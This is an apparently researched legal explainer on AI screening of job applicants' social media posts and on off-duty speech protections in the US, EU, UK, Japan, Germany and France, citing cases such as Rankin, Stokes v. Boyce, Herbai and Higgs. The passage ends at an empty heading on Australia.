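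Colorado's 2024 law on AI never took effect, though many guides still describe it. The governor replaced it on May 14, 2026, weeks before its starting date, according to Morrison Foerster (2026). The new law drops the required risk management programs and yearly impact assessments. It instead provides for advance notice, disclosures after a decision and certain rights for the people affected, according to Seyfarth's *Colorado Enacts Artificial Intelligence Replacement Law* (2026). National Law Review notes that it covers job applicants and employees, whom the state's general privacy law excludes. The state published draft rules in August, and a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could still challenge the law once the rules are final.

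None of these state and city regulators seems to have brought a public case over AI screening of posts. Congress could override some state AI laws, but the most detailed federal draft would still let states regulate AI in employment.

### The European Union

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers public posts as well as private ones. Anyone who collects them for an employer, whether a screening firm or a manager with a chatbot, needs a legal basis. Denise's signature lets a screening go ahead in the US, but in the EU it would usually not be enough, because regulators doubt that someone who needs a job can freely refuse. A private employer would more likely rely on its legitimate interests, and would have to show that the search is necessary for a real purpose and that the applicant's interests don't outweigh its own.

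In a joint opinion in 2017, the EU's data protection authorities advised employers not to assume that they may use a profile just because it is public. They said employers should consider whether the profile is professional or private, collect only what is relevant to the job, and inform applicants in advance. They also opposed routine monitoring of current employees' profiles. An employer will struggle to justify a search as necessary if it can't show that the results are useful, so the lack of evidence that posts predict conduct at work matters legally.

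Stricter rules cover special categories of data, including political opinions, religious beliefs, union membership, health and sexual orientation. An employer generally can't process these unless a specific exception applies. One exception covers information a person has "manifestly made public", but the employer still needs an ordinary legal basis.

The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this exception narrowly in a 2023 case about Meta. Liking or sharing something doesn't make the information manifestly public unless the user has deliberately chosen settings that open it to an unlimited audience. The court also held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them during collection, a single sensitive item can make the whole collection unlawful unless an exception applies. Screening firms usually collect everything first and remove protected traits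 from the report later, which may be too late to comply with EU law.

The GDPR also restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have a legal or similarly significant effect, such as denying someone a job. An employer can make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorizes them or if the person explicitly consents. Having a person make the final decision doesn't always avoid the rule. In a 2023 case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a bank draws heavily on it. A screening firm could face the same argument if its customers reject nearly everyone it flags.

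The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including those that evaluate job candidates or monitor workers' behavior. The Act exempts systems that perform minor tasks, but not if they profile people, so a product that assesses applicants' posts would almost certainly be high-risk. Its maker will have to manage risks, check data quality, keep technical records and design the system for human oversight. Employers will have to assign competent people to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants about it.

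The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them for employment systems until December 2, 2027 at the latest, so the date that binds employers depends on the amended text. Some bans have applied since February 2025, including one on AI systems that build facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet. This ban affects firms that match applicants' faces to online accounts.

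Under the GDPR, national data protection authorities can fine companies up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and individuals can claim compensation. National market authorities will enforce most of the AI Act's duties on employers. No authority seems to have announced a fine for AI screening of applicants' posts, but a German case shows how a claim could work. A university searched for an applicant on Google, found a report of his criminal conviction and rejected him. In 2024, the regional labor court in Düsseldorf accepted that the university could run the search but awarded him €1,000 because the university hadn't told him about the data it collected. A company that made the same mistake with thousands of applicants could owe much more.

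### The United Kingdom

Britain kept the GDPR's main rules after it left the EU. Cyprus Mail reports that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces them, warns employers that they will rarely have a lawful reason or a real need to run intrusive checks with special software, especially if the checks turn up information that isn't public. British firms such as EBC Global still sell social media checks. The warning doesn't ban these checks, but it means an employer should be able to explain why a reference or an interview wouldn't have been enough.

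In February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the British rules on automated decisions. Before then, employers could make significant decisions by software alone only in the same three situations as in the EU. They can now do so on most legal bases, including legitimate interests, if they inform the person, let them respond and contest the decision, and offer human intervention. The stricter limits still apply to decisions that use special categories of data. Long posting histories nearly always contain some of this data, so the change may help employers that rank résumés more than those that screen posts.

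The ICO can fine companies up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but it doesn't seem to have fined anyone for screening applicants' posts. In 2024 it audited companies that sell AI recruitment tools and found that some had gathered more information than they needed, partly from social media, and kept it indefinitely without candidates' knowledge. It made almost 300 recommendations.

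### Japan

Japan goes further than Britain or the EU in telling employers what not to find out about applicants. Under the Employment Security Act and the labor ministry's guidelines, employers should not collect information about applicants' beliefs, union membership, family origin or other matters that could lead to discrimination, unless the job specifically requires it. They then have to explain the purpose and collect the information from the applicant. The ministry's advice on fair recruitment also discourages questions about religion, the political party an applicant supports and favorite newspapers, as well as background investigations that could reveal such things.

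Japan's general privacy law is more permissive because it lets companies collect sensitive information that people have published themselves. The recruitment rules matter more here because, under them, posting something publicly doesn't by itself permit employers to collect it. An AI search of Denise's whole history would be hard to reconcile with these rules, since the software would collect her opinions along with any threats. A search limited to threats might come closer to complying, but the software would still have to process her other posts to find them.

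Japan's labor ministry can order an employer to change its practices, and an employer that disobeys can face up to six months in prison or a fine of up to 300,000 yen. The ministry usually gives advice first, and it does not appear to have issued any public order over AI screening of posts. Meanwhile, Japanese investigation firms offer to find applicants' secret social media accounts.

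## Protection of off-duty speech in the United States

American workers' protection for what they post depends mainly on who employs them. The First Amendment restricts only the government, including public schools and universities. Private employers can dismiss most workers at will, meaning for any reason the law doesn't forbid, or for no reason. A nurse at a county hospital can therefore sue if she is dismissed for a political post, while a nurse at a private hospital who posts the same words may have no claim. Any protection for the private nurse is most likely to come from state law. Volokh and Bambauer (2025) say that roughly half the states limit some private restrictions on speech and political activity, especially those that employers impose.

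### The test for government workers

The Supreme Court built the test for government workers over several decades. It has four steps:

1. Official duties. The worker must have spoken as a private citizen. In Garcetti v. Ceballos (2006), a prosecutor lost because he had made his criticism in an office memo that it was his job to write. Posts on a personal account usually pass this step.

2. Public concern. The speech must address something that matters to the public. In Connick v. Myers (1983), a prosecutor lost after handing colleagues a questionnaire about transfers and morale, which the Court considered mostly a personal grievance.

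3. Balance. The court weighs the value of the speech against the employer's interest in providing an efficient public service. In Pickering v. Board of Education (1968), a teacher who had criticized the school board's spending in a letter to a newspaper won. The employer has to justify the dismissal, but it can act on a reasonable prediction of disruption without waiting for any to occur.

4. Cause. The worker must show that the speech was a substantial reason for the dismissal. The employer still wins if it proves that it would have dismissed the worker anyway.

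In Rankin v. McPherson (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four for a worker fired over a remark that many employers would consider indefensible. In March 1981 Ardith McPherson, a 19-year-old clerk in a Texas constable's office, heard on the radio that someone had tried to assassinate President Reagan. While talking with a coworker about Reagan's cuts to welfare programs, she said, "if they go for him again, I hope they get him." Another employee overheard her, and the constable fired her.

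Garcetti came later, but McPherson would have passed that step easily because her job was typing court data into a computer. Her remark addressed a public concern because she made it in a conversation about the president's policies just after news of the attack. Its offensiveness didn't matter at this step, although a real threat to kill the president would have had no protection. The balance also favored her. No member of the public had heard the remark, she had no confidential or policymaking role, and the constable testified that he hadn't considered whether she had disrupted the office. He fired her for the remark, so nobody disputed the cause of her firing.

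Justice Antonin Scalia argued in dissent that a law enforcement agency doesn't have to keep an employee who would "ride with the cops and cheer for the robbers". The majority agreed that employees with more authority or public contact have to be more careful about what they say, so an armed officer might have lost the case for saying the same thing. The Court didn't have to decide whether the outcome would have changed if thousands of people had read the remark and phoned the constable. Judges have faced that question repeatedly since September 2025.

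### The dismissals over posts about Charlie Kirk

A gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk at a Utah university on September 10, 2025. Within about two months, employers had fired, suspended, investigated or disciplined more than 600 people over comments about his death, according to a Reuters count in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The Charlie Kirk purge* (2025). They came from at least 45 states, and more than 350 worked in education. The true number is probably higher, since many employers don't disclose dismissals.

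Some of the posts celebrated the killing, including one that read, "One down, plenty to go." But at least a dozen of those who lost their jobs or were suspended had condemned the killing. Other posts were ambiguous. Lauren Vaughn, a kindergarten assistant in South Carolina, quoted Kirk's own statement that some gun deaths were "worth it" to preserve gun rights, and added "Thoughts and prayers." She says the prayer was sincere, while the school district said the post appeared to endorse the murder.

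Many of the cases Reuters describes began with a screenshot and a public campaign. Libs of TikTok, a right-wing account with a large following, shared the names and profiles of at least 134 people in the week after the shooting. In at least five cases, campaigners blamed people for comments someone else had made. Privacy settings gave little protection. Suzanne Swierc, a health educator at Ball State University in Indiana, had restricted her Facebook posts, but someone circulated a screenshot.

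The fullest ruling for an employer came in March 2026, in Stokes v. Boyce. Lauren Stokes, an executive assistant at the University of Mississippi, had reposted a statement that called people like Kirk "reimagined Klan members" and said she had no prayers for him. She deleted it after four and a half hours and apologized, but the university fired her. *Yet Again with the Heckler's Veto in a Government Employee Speech Case* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes the judge's account of the disruption. Stokes received threats and couldn't do her work, the university canceled a student fundraising event, police patrolled around her office, and her colleagues spent their time monitoring the reaction. The judge concluded that the disruption outweighed her interest in speaking.

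Stokes managed a calendar and booked travel, so her job was about as far from policymaking as McPherson's. The main difference between the cases was the public reaction. Wilder (2026), in *Former Ole Miss employee disputes university's claims of disruption*, reports that Stokes has appealed, arguing that the university gave in to a heckler's veto, in which opponents silence a speaker by creating the disruption themselves. Mississippi's state auditor helped spread her post by sharing a screenshot and tagging the university.

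Courts generally reject a heckler's veto when the government prosecutes or fines a speaker, but The Volokh Conspiracy explains that they often accept one when the government acts as an employer. The usual justification is that the government hires people to do a job and needn't keep someone whose presence harms it more than their work helps. But this gives people who want a worker fired a reason to complain as loudly as they can.

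Workers have done better when the employer had little evidence of disruption. In September 2025, a federal judge ordered the University of South Dakota to reinstate Phillip Michael Hook, an art professor, because he was likely to win his case (Bloomberg Government, *South Dakota Professor’s Reinstatement Ordered After Kirk Posts*, 2025). In Florida, an administrative judge recommended ending a teacher's suspension and giving her back pay (Goñi-Lessan, *Florida court says teacher who made Kirk comments should be reinstated*, 2026). Judges have also refused to dismiss claims by an Arkansas health worker (Bloomberg Government, *Arkansas Health Worker Fired for Kirk Posts Can Proceed With Suit*, 2026) and a Tennessee state employee (Akers, *Court denies state’s effort to dismiss employee’s lawsuit over Charlie Kirk comments*), though both still have to prove their cases.

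An investigation is harder to stop than a dismissal. In April 2026 a judge declined to block Texas's education agency from investigating teachers' posts about Kirk, according to Bloomberg Law's *Texas Teachers Fail to Halt Charlie Kirk Social Media Probes* (2026).

Judges have also disagreed about whether officials should pay damages personally. Qualified immunity protects officials unless earlier cases had made clear that their conduct was unlawful. The judge in Stokes's case granted it to the university's chancellor. According to the ACLU of Florida, a judge in another case let Erika Santos, a college employee, sue her former supervisor because earlier Supreme Court rulings had given "fair warning". The college's memo had cited no evidence of disruption, which probably explains much of the difference between the rulings.

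### What the settlements show

Most of the workers who have received money got it through settlements. The table combines details from Michigan Public's *After losing jobs for posting about Charlie Kirk* (2026) and Jarrett's *Schools, Counties Losing Thousands After Firings Over Kirk Comments* (2026).

| Worker | What the post said | Settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Tamar Shirinian, professor, Tennessee | The world is better off without Kirk, with insults about him and his wife | $1.9 million |
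| Darren Michael, professor, Tennessee | A 2023 news headline about Kirk's view of gun deaths | $500,000 and his job back |
| Brittney Brown, state biologist, Florida | A joke that whales cared as little about the shooting as Kirk did about school shootings | $485,000 |
| Suzanne Swierc, health educator, Indiana | "If you think Charlie Kirk was a wonderful person, we can't be friends" | $225,000 |
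| Melissa Crook, teacher, Iowa | She didn't wish death on anyone, but his absence was a blessing | $145,000 |
| Maria Ruhtenberg, public defender, Iowa | "You reap what you sow", and that the killer should go to prison | $125,000, after a state appeal restored her job |

A Georgia teacher, Michelle Mickens, received $287,500, including legal fees. These seven settlements total about $3.7 million, more than half of which is Shirinian's. Axios' *$2 million and counting paid out in Charlie Kirk settlements* (2026) reported a lower total in May, before Shirinian settled. That total also includes an $835,000 settlement, not from an employment case, for a retired police officer whom a Tennessee sheriff had jailed over a meme.

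Settlements don't bind later courts, and an employer may settle a case it could have won. The chairman of the University of Tennessee's board said further litigation would have taken time and money away from the university's mission. Harsher posts also didn't consistently bring smaller settlements. Shirinian's post was the harshest in the table and brought the largest payment.

Shirinian and Brown had both lost their first requests in court. In November 2025 a judge said that Brown hadn't yet shown that her speech outweighed her agency's interests in protecting its credibility and avoiding disruption, according to Bloomberg Government's *Scientist Fired for Kirk Post Loses First Court Bid for Rehiring* (2025). The agency told the court that it had received hundreds of messages about her post, but it later produced only dozens of complaints, and the court sanctioned the agency. A worker who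 loses an early ruling may therefore still win a good settlement once the employer must hand over its records.

If a government employer's screening software finds a post that nobody has complained about, the employer has no disruption to point to. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, courts are much more likely to side with a worker when hardly anyone noticed the post except management and a few complainants. In Ruhtenberg's case, the state had received one complaint and one media inquiry. An employer could still argue that a post showed the worker to be unfit, for example if a police officer had written that he enjoyed hurting suspects. A flag for "politics" would be harder to defend, because the category suggests that the employer was looking for opinions.

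### State laws for private workers

By June 2026, every resolved Kirk case that Michigan Public knew of involved someone who had worked for the government or a public institution. Private employers also fired people. Delta Air Lines said that some employees' comments were in "stark contrast" to its values. Kimberly Hunt, who worked for an Arizona construction firm, lost her job over a video captioned "Save your tears for his victims, not him."

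The Supreme Court held in 2024 that officials may not coerce private parties into punishing speech, so a private worker can have a constitutional claim if the employer acted under such coercion. A Coast Guard contractor who lost his job over comments about Kirk is suing Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, and in September 2026 a judge refused to dismiss the case, according to Raw Story's *Judge rules against Hegseth in wrongful termination case* (2026). Without government coercion, private workers depend on statutes for protection.

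Eugene Volokh, in *Private Employees’ Speech and Political Activity*, surveyed those statutes in 2012 and estimated that about half of Americans lived where some law protected private employees' speech or political activity. The oldest date from 1868, when Republicans feared that Southern employers would punish workers for their votes. The laws differ greatly in what they cover:

| State | What the law protects | Main exception | Does it cover applicants? |
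|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | Speech that the First Amendment or the state constitution would protect from the government | Speech that substantially interferes with the worker's performance or working relationship with the employer | Probably not |
| California | Political activity | None in the text | Yes |
| New York | Campaigning, fundraising and running for office, as well as legal recreation and use of legal products | A material conflict with the employer's business interests | Yes |
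| Colorado | Any lawful activity off the premises and outside working hours | A job-related restriction, or a conflict of interest | No, only dismissal |
| North Dakota | Any lawful activity off the premises and outside working hours | A direct conflict with essential business interests, or a job-related requirement | Yes |

The broadest wording doesn't always give the most protection. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Laws Protecting Private Employees' Speech and Political Activity Against Employer Retaliation* describes a Colorado case in which a Delta employee criticized the airline in a letter to a newspaper. The court agreed that the law covered letters but ruled for Delta because it found that the job required some public loyalty. Law360's *The Many Ways Private Employee Speech Is Protected* argues that courts should read such exceptions narrowly, or the exceptions will cancel the protection.

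New York's law protects campaigning for a candidate but doesn't mention expressing a political opinion, so a worker may have to argue that posting one was recreation. Courts have counted an argument about politics at a social event and a vigil as recreation, but a court rejected this claim for picketing because the worker had picketed as a protest and not for leisure. A lawyer could compare an angry post to the activities that courts accepted or to the picketing.

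California law forbids employers from having a rule or policy that controls workers' political activities. The state's supreme court has applied the law to hiring, and in 1979 it interpreted political activity to include openly identifying as gay. One manager's private dislike of an applicant's politics may not amount to a policy, but an employer arguably has one if it tells its screening firm to flag "politics" and rejects the people flagged. Using software could therefore make it easier for a rejected applicant to win a case, if the applicant learns what the software was set to flag.

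Denise's four flagged posts would have different protection in each state. North Dakota's law would probably cover all of them, so the bank would need to show that a joke about a printer directly conflicted with an essential business interest. In New York, the beer-garden photograph shows the legal use of a legal product, which employers may not hold against an applicant. California's law wouldn't cover the photograph or the printer joke, because neither is political. In Colorado, she would have no claim as an applicant, but she might have one if continuous monitoring found the same posts after the bank hired her.

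Several states have changed their laws since 2012. Volokh (2022) adds a Utah statute to the earlier list. The statute protects lawful expression of religious, political or personal convictions outside the workplace, covers job applicants, and has an exception for direct conflicts with essential business interests. In 2021 New York added cannabis to the legal products its law protects, which makes it risky to screen posts for cannabis use there. Colorado's supreme court ruled in 2015 that the state's law doesn't protect cannabis use, because it isn't lawful activity while federal law forbids it. In 2022 Connecticut extended its law to cover threats of discipline as well as discipline.

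### Posts about pay and conditions

The National Labor Relations Act, a federal law, protects some posts in every state. It gives most private-sector workers below the rank of supervisor the right to act together over pay and working conditions, whether or not they have a union. It doesn't cover political activity that is too remote from the person's employment, according to Fisher Phillips' *Political Speech In Workplace Not As Free As On Street*.

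Even a "like" can be legally protected. A former employee of Triple Play, a sports bar in Connecticut, complained on Facebook that the owners couldn't do the tax paperwork correctly and that she now owed money. Vincent Spinella, a current employee, liked the post. His coworker Jillian Sanzone commented that she owed money too and added an insult. The bar fired both. In *Triple Play v. National Labor Relations Board* (2015), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the labor board's finding that the firings were illegal. Four current employees had taken part in the Facebook discussion, which continued one they had started at work about tax withholding.

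The bar argued that Sanzone and Spinella had lost their protection because customers could see the obscenities. The court replied that customers could see almost any Facebook post, so accepting this argument might chill nearly all employee speech online. Workers can lose protection by telling deliberate or reckless lies, or by attacking the employer's products without any connection to a labor dispute, but Sanzone and Spinella had done neither. The court issued its ruling as a summary order, so it doesn't bind later courts.

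The board also held that Spinella's like endorsed, at most, the original complaint about taxes, and not everything that other people wrote below it. Screening software that shows an employer a like next to the whole thread may lead the employer to treat it as an endorsement of the whole thread. A "disparagement" category is also risky, because the Act often protects complaints about an employer.

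Denise's complaint about pay at her last job might have this protection if she was discussing pay with her coworkers or trying to get them to act. If she was only venting to her sister, it probably wouldn't. The bank couldn't tell the difference from a report that quotes her sentence without the replies. The Act also bars employers from refusing to hire applicants because they support a union.

The labor board has long allowed employers to notice open union activity, but not to go out of their way to watch it or to make workers think they are being watched. A supervisor who comes across a public post about a strike has probably done nothing wrong, but software that checks every employee's accounts for the word "union" looks much more like illegal surveillance. It is less clear how the rule applies to software that collects everything and flags only threats.

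In 2022 the board's general counsel, who decides which cases to bring, proposed treating intrusive electronic monitoring as presumptively illegal if it would discourage a reasonable worker from organizing. An acting successor withdrew the memo in February 2025. The board had never adopted the proposal, so its older rules on surveillance didn't change. For most of 2025 the board had too few members to decide cases. In 2023 it had made broad workplace rules, including social media policies, easier for workers to challenge, and it doesn't seem to have reversed that decision as of early December 2026. Its position could still change, so an employer would be unwise to treat the memo's withdrawal as permission to monitor organizing.

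### Why employers sometimes have to act

An employer that ignores a worker's posts can break the law too. In Okonowsky v. Garland (2024), a psychologist at a federal prison in California found that a corrections lieutenant ran an Instagram page full of sexist and racist memes, some about her. More than 100 of the prison's employees followed the page. She complained, but managers were slow to respond, and the posts about her continued. A lower court dismissed her harassment claim because the lieutenant had posted none of it at work. The federal appeals court for the western states reversed, holding that posts made outside the workplace can contribute to a hostile work environment if they affect a colleague's working conditions.

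The ruling gives employers a good reason to investigate a complaint about posts that target a colleague. It doesn't require them to search everyone's accounts, since the psychologist had reported the posts to her managers herself. Continuous monitoring might increase an employer's legal risk. If the software flags a worker's abuse of a colleague and nobody acts, the colleague can use the flag as evidence that the employer knew.

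Employers also have an interest in choosing whom they associate with. Volokh doubts that laws restricting private employers are wise, because employers may reasonably not want to be connected with people whose views they despise, and because a worker's speech can drive away customers and upset colleagues. A small firm that loses half its customers over one employee's posts can't simply absorb the loss. But The Volokh Conspiracy also notes that if free speech is valuable because it supports democratic self-government, the threat of losing a job interferes with self-government wherever the person works.

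The argument is strongest for organizations that exist to promote a cause. A gun control group could hardly keep a spokesperson who campaigned for looser gun laws every weekend. The First Amendment protects such groups' freedom of association, and in 2023 a federal appeals court let an anti-abortion pregnancy center challenge a New York law restricting its choice of staff on that ground. A bank hiring someone to answer customers' calls has a much weaker argument.

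### Why rejected applicants rarely know the reason

Workers who lose a job over a post usually know why. Vaughn received a letter that called her remarks "inflammatory, unprofessional, and inappropriate", and Ruhtenberg was dismissed less than five days after her first post. A rejected applicant usually gets a form email or no reply. If a screening firm prepared a report on the applicant, the applicant has rights to notice and to dispute errors, but a manager who searched alone does not have to tell the applicant.

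A lawsuit is a poor way for job applicants to find out whether an employer rejected them because of their online speech. Before a court makes the employer hand over its records, the applicant has to describe facts that make the claim plausible, and most of those facts are in the employer's records.

Suppose Denise does get her report and it contains a flag for politics. This proves that the bank received the flag, but not that it rejected her because of it. The bank can say that another candidate had more experience, and with dozens of applicants this will often be true. If the software combines the flag with other information into a score, the manager who rejects her may not know that the post made a difference.

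Applicants for government jobs have the same difficulty, although the Constitution gives them more protection. The Supreme Court ruled in 1990 that governments generally can't reject people for ordinary jobs because of the party they support. Suppose 200 people apply to a state agency for ten such jobs, the software flags 12 of them for politics, and the agency secretly rejects all 12. If the agency had ignored the flags and chosen at random, there would still have been a 53% chance that it hired none of the 12. So even an applicant who learned all 12 names would have almost no evidence of discrimination.

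If the same thing happened in ten separate rounds of hiring, the chance would fall to about 0.2%, which would be strong evidence. But only the agency and perhaps its screening firm would have the records from all ten rounds, while each applicant would see only one rejection. Regulators could look for such patterns by sending applications from invented people, as Acquisti and Fong did. Such tests could show that an employer tends to reject people with certain views, but not why it rejected Denise.

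## Protection of off-duty speech in other countries

Most wealthy democracies outside the United States require employers to have a good reason for dismissing someone, at least after a trial period. A 1982 International Labour Organization convention rules out political opinion as a reason. About 35 countries have ratified it, including France and Australia. Germany and Britain haven't, but their own laws also require a good reason.

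A worker who loses a job over a post can usually make the employer defend the decision in court. Judges weigh the worker's freedom of expression against the harm to the employer, and often ask whether a warning would have been enough. They differ on how much evidence of harm an employer needs and how much restraint to expect from public servants. Some countries protect almost any political opinion, while others protect only certain kinds of belief. Job applicants have less protection in most of these countries, because dismissal laws cover only people who have been hired.

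### The European Court of Human Rights

The European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of expression in 46 countries, including Britain and Turkey. A worker who has lost in the national courts can complain to the European Court of Human Rights. The complaint is against the country, even if a private company dismissed the worker, because the country's courts have a duty to protect expression at work.

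Csaba Herbai worked on pay and staffing at a Hungarian bank. In January 2011 he helped start a website for human resources specialists. His profile there said he worked for a large domestic bank but didn't name it. He wrote an article about how a new 16% income tax might affect pay and bonuses. The bank fired him in February for breaching confidentiality and harming its economic interests. Hungary's highest ordinary court sided with the bank, and the Constitutional Court held that the article wasn't protected as free speech because it was of professional rather than public interest.

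In *Herbai v. Hungary* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights considered the nature of the speech, the author's motives, the damage to the employer and the severity of the penalty. It ruled unanimously for Herbai, holding that speech about professional matters is also protected and that he had written to share knowledge rather than to air a grievance. The court accepted that an employer may act before any disruption is visible, but neither the bank nor the Hungarian court had tried to explain how the article could have hurt the bank. Nobody had considered a lighter penalty either. Nearly nine years after Herbai lost his job, the European court awarded him €10,000 plus €4,800 in costs, but refused his claim for €29,478 in lost income.

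In 2016, Turkey's education ministry fired Selma Melike, a cleaner who had worked in public institutions since 1996, for liking several Facebook posts. One protested against the killing of a Kurdish lawyer and promised that people would not stay silent. Another claimed that teachers and imams were raping pupils under the governing party. The disciplinary board split two to two, with both union members on her side, and the chairman's casting vote went against her. A labor court agreed that the likes were not violence or threats, but upheld the dismissal because parents and pupils might see the post about teachers and because political posts could disturb the peace at work. Melike replied that no parent or teacher had complained and the posts had received 14 likes at most.

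The European Court of Human Rights ruled for the dismissed worker in *Melike c. Turquie* (2021, in French). It found that the Turkish courts had not properly examined what the posts said, their context or how many people her likes could have reached, and that dismissal without compensation was an extremely severe penalty. The court also gave a like less weight than a share, because a like expresses sympathy with a post without actively spreading it. A screening report that counts likes, shares and original posts together hides this difference.

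Judges and other officials owe the public more restraint in their speech than a cleaner does, but they also have a right to free speech. Vasilică-Cristi Danileţ, a Romanian judge with about 50,000 Facebook followers, published two posts in January 2019 that led to disciplinary proceedings. In one, he warned against political control of public institutions and asked what would happen if the army appeared on the streets to defend democracy. In the other, he shared an interview with a prosecutor and praised him as having "some blood in his veins". A disciplinary body cut his pay by 5% for two months.

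The Grand Chamber, the court's highest panel, ruled for him by ten votes to seven in *Danileţ v. Romania* (2025). Knops (2026), in *Individual or always a judge?*, groups its test into five criteria, none of which automatically outranks the others:

1. The content and form of the message
2. The context, and the capacity in which the person was speaking
3. The consequences
4. The severity of the penalty
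5. The procedural safeguards

The majority thought that Danileţ should have written more clearly about the army, but found no call to violence. It also found that the Romanian authorities had failed to explain why the idiom about blood was improper enough to punish. Even a small pay cut could discourage other judges from speaking, according to the court's press release, *Violation of judge’s right to freedom of expression* (2025). The seven dissenters replied that judges who don't speak Romanian shouldn't second-guess Romanian authorities about the tone of a Romanian phrase. Their objection is reasonable, and it applies equally to an employer who relies on a model's reading of an idiom in a language that none of its staff speak.

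The criteria in Danileţ's case cover photographs, videos and likes, but they apply only to judges and prosecutors. The factors in Herbai's case are a better guide for other workers.

In all three cases the court mainly objected that national authorities hadn't given good enough reasons for punishing the worker. It left open the possibility that such posts could justify a penalty, so an employer has a much better chance of defending one if it documents real harm and tries a warning first. In 2011 the Grand Chamber accepted the dismissal of Spanish bakery delivery workers whose union newsletter had carried a crude cartoon of two colleagues and a manager. It considered the cartoon a personal attack that went beyond criticism.

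### Britain

British workers can challenge a dismissal in two main ways. The Equality Act 2010 forbids discrimination because of a religious or philosophical belief, and the law on unfair dismissal requires employers to have a fair reason, whatever the worker believes.

The leading case on belief concerns Kristie Higgs, who worked at an English school. In 2018, after six years there, she shared Facebook posts that opposed teaching children about gender fluidity and same-sex marriage. She had copied most of the text from other people. One parent complained, and the school fired her.

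Under the Court of Appeal's *Kristie Higgs v Farmor’s School* (2025), an employer discriminates unlawfully if it dismisses someone merely for expressing a protected belief, even if it fears that the belief will offend customers or parents. It may dismiss someone for the way they expressed the belief, but only if something in the wording was objectionable and dismissal was a proportionate response.

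The school cited insulting phrases such as "the LGBT crowd" and the risk to its reputation. The judges found the language provocative but saw no hatred or disgust for gay or trans people. Nothing suggested that Higgs would treat pupils differently, and few people could see her account. The judges called her conduct unwise but ruled that dismissal was disproportionate. In June 2025 the UK Supreme Court refused the school permission to appeal (*Higgs (Respondent) v Farmor's School (Appellant)*).

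A flag for "intolerance" therefore gives a British employer very little to rely on. The employer still has to identify the objectionable words, separate them from the belief and explain why a warning wouldn't be enough. Higgs's limited audience also counted in her favor, and a post that only screening software has noticed may have reached even fewer people.

Political beliefs can qualify for the same protection. The University of Bristol dismissed David Miller, a sociology professor, in 2021 after he called Zionism racist and described Jewish student groups as part of an Israeli lobbying campaign. He made these comments at an online event, to a newspaper and in an email to a student journalist, so they were more closely connected to his work than Higgs's posts were to hers. In August 2026, the Employment Appeal Tribunal upheld the finding that his dismissal was discriminatory (*University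 of Bristol v Dr David Miller*, 2026). It also upheld the decision to halve his unfair dismissal compensation because of his own conduct. The original tribunal had estimated a 30% chance that he would have been fairly dismissed by October 2023 anyway, because of social media comments he made long after his actual dismissal. The appeal judges found that this estimate needed a better explanation, but they didn't rule out using later posts to reduce an award.

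Most angry posts don't express a protected belief, because British tribunals require the belief to be genuine, coherent and serious, and more than an opinion based on the latest news. Calling a minister useless probably isn't enough. A worker dismissed for such a post has to rely on unfair dismissal law, under which a tribunal asks whether a reasonable employer could have dismissed them. A claim normally requires two years' service, due to fall to six months in January 2027. No minimum service is required if the dismissal relates to the worker's political opinions, but the worker still has to show that it was unfair.

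After failing to get an office job, DHL warehouse worker Pawel Ignatowicz posted his written grievance on Facebook and added that capitalism was an evil dictatorship. Three people commented and six liked it. DHL dismissed him, but he won his case at a tribunal. It found that nobody had asked him to delete the post, that there was no evidence he had received the social media policy, and that there was little sign of harm beyond gossip in the warehouse.

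DHL had also taken into account other posts, including one in which Ignatowicz told email scammers and "all of my other enemies" that they had dug graves for their own children. The tribunal considered this post irrelevant to his job. In *DHL Services Limited v Pawel Ignatowicz* (2026), an Employment Appeal Tribunal judge pointed out that the tribunal hadn't analyzed the reference to other enemies, who might have included DHL staff. The finding of unfair dismissal stands, but a tribunal must decide again whether he gets his job back and how far he was to blame, this time considering his freedom of expression. Even with the full text and a hearing, the judges found it hard to determine whom he was threatening.

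### Germany and France

German law protects employees from unjustified dismissal once they have worked for six months in a business with more than ten employees. They owe their employer a duty of consideration, but they don't have to share its views. They can criticize it sharply, but gross insults, deliberate lies and serious disruption can justify dismissal, usually after a warning. Political opinions unconnected with the job rarely justify dismissal. Public employees also owe loyalty to the constitution, and churches, political parties and media companies may expect more sympathy with their aims than ordinary businesses can.

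In May 2024, a Berlin labor court upheld the dismissal of a trainee at the publisher Axel Springer who had posted a YouTube video accusing the company of spreading lies in its coverage of the Hamas attack on Israel. He was still in his probation period, when German employers need no particular reason to dismiss someone, and he had attacked the company's own journalism. The case is therefore weak evidence of what would happen to a permanent bank employee who posted about the same war.

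German law doesn't always protect what workers write in private chats. In August 2023 the Federal Labor Court considered the case of an airline employee who had insulted superiors and colleagues, partly in racist and violent terms, in a WhatsApp group of up to seven friends. Another member showed the messages to someone outside the group, and they reached the employer. Lower courts had treated the chat as confidential, but the Federal Labor Court disagreed and sent the case back. It held that someone who writes such things about colleagues has to explain why he could expect several other people to keep them secret.

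French employers generally can't discipline workers for something they do in their private lives unless it also breaches a duty under the employment contract. In December 2023, France's highest civil court applied this rule to a man who had left his Facebook account open on his work computer. The colleague covering for him found a private conversation in which the man suggested that the colleague owed a promotion to his sexual orientation. The employer dismissed the man, but the court ruled against the employer because a private conversation that the man had never meant to make public couldn't breach his contract.

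Both cases began with insulting messages about a colleague, but the French worker won, while the German worker has to justify his expectation of secrecy. The French conversation, however, was between two people and far less violent. The French rule also has limits. In 2020 the same court upheld the dismissal of a manager at the clothing company Petit Bateau who had shown her Facebook friends a picture of an unreleased collection, which one of them passed on. Her account was private, but she had broken a duty of confidentiality. A French employer may sometimes also dismiss someone on non-disciplinary grounds if their private conduct seriously disrupts work.

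French law explicitly protects political opinions. If an employer dismisses someone for their political opinions, the dismissal is void and the worker can ask for the job back.

### Australia

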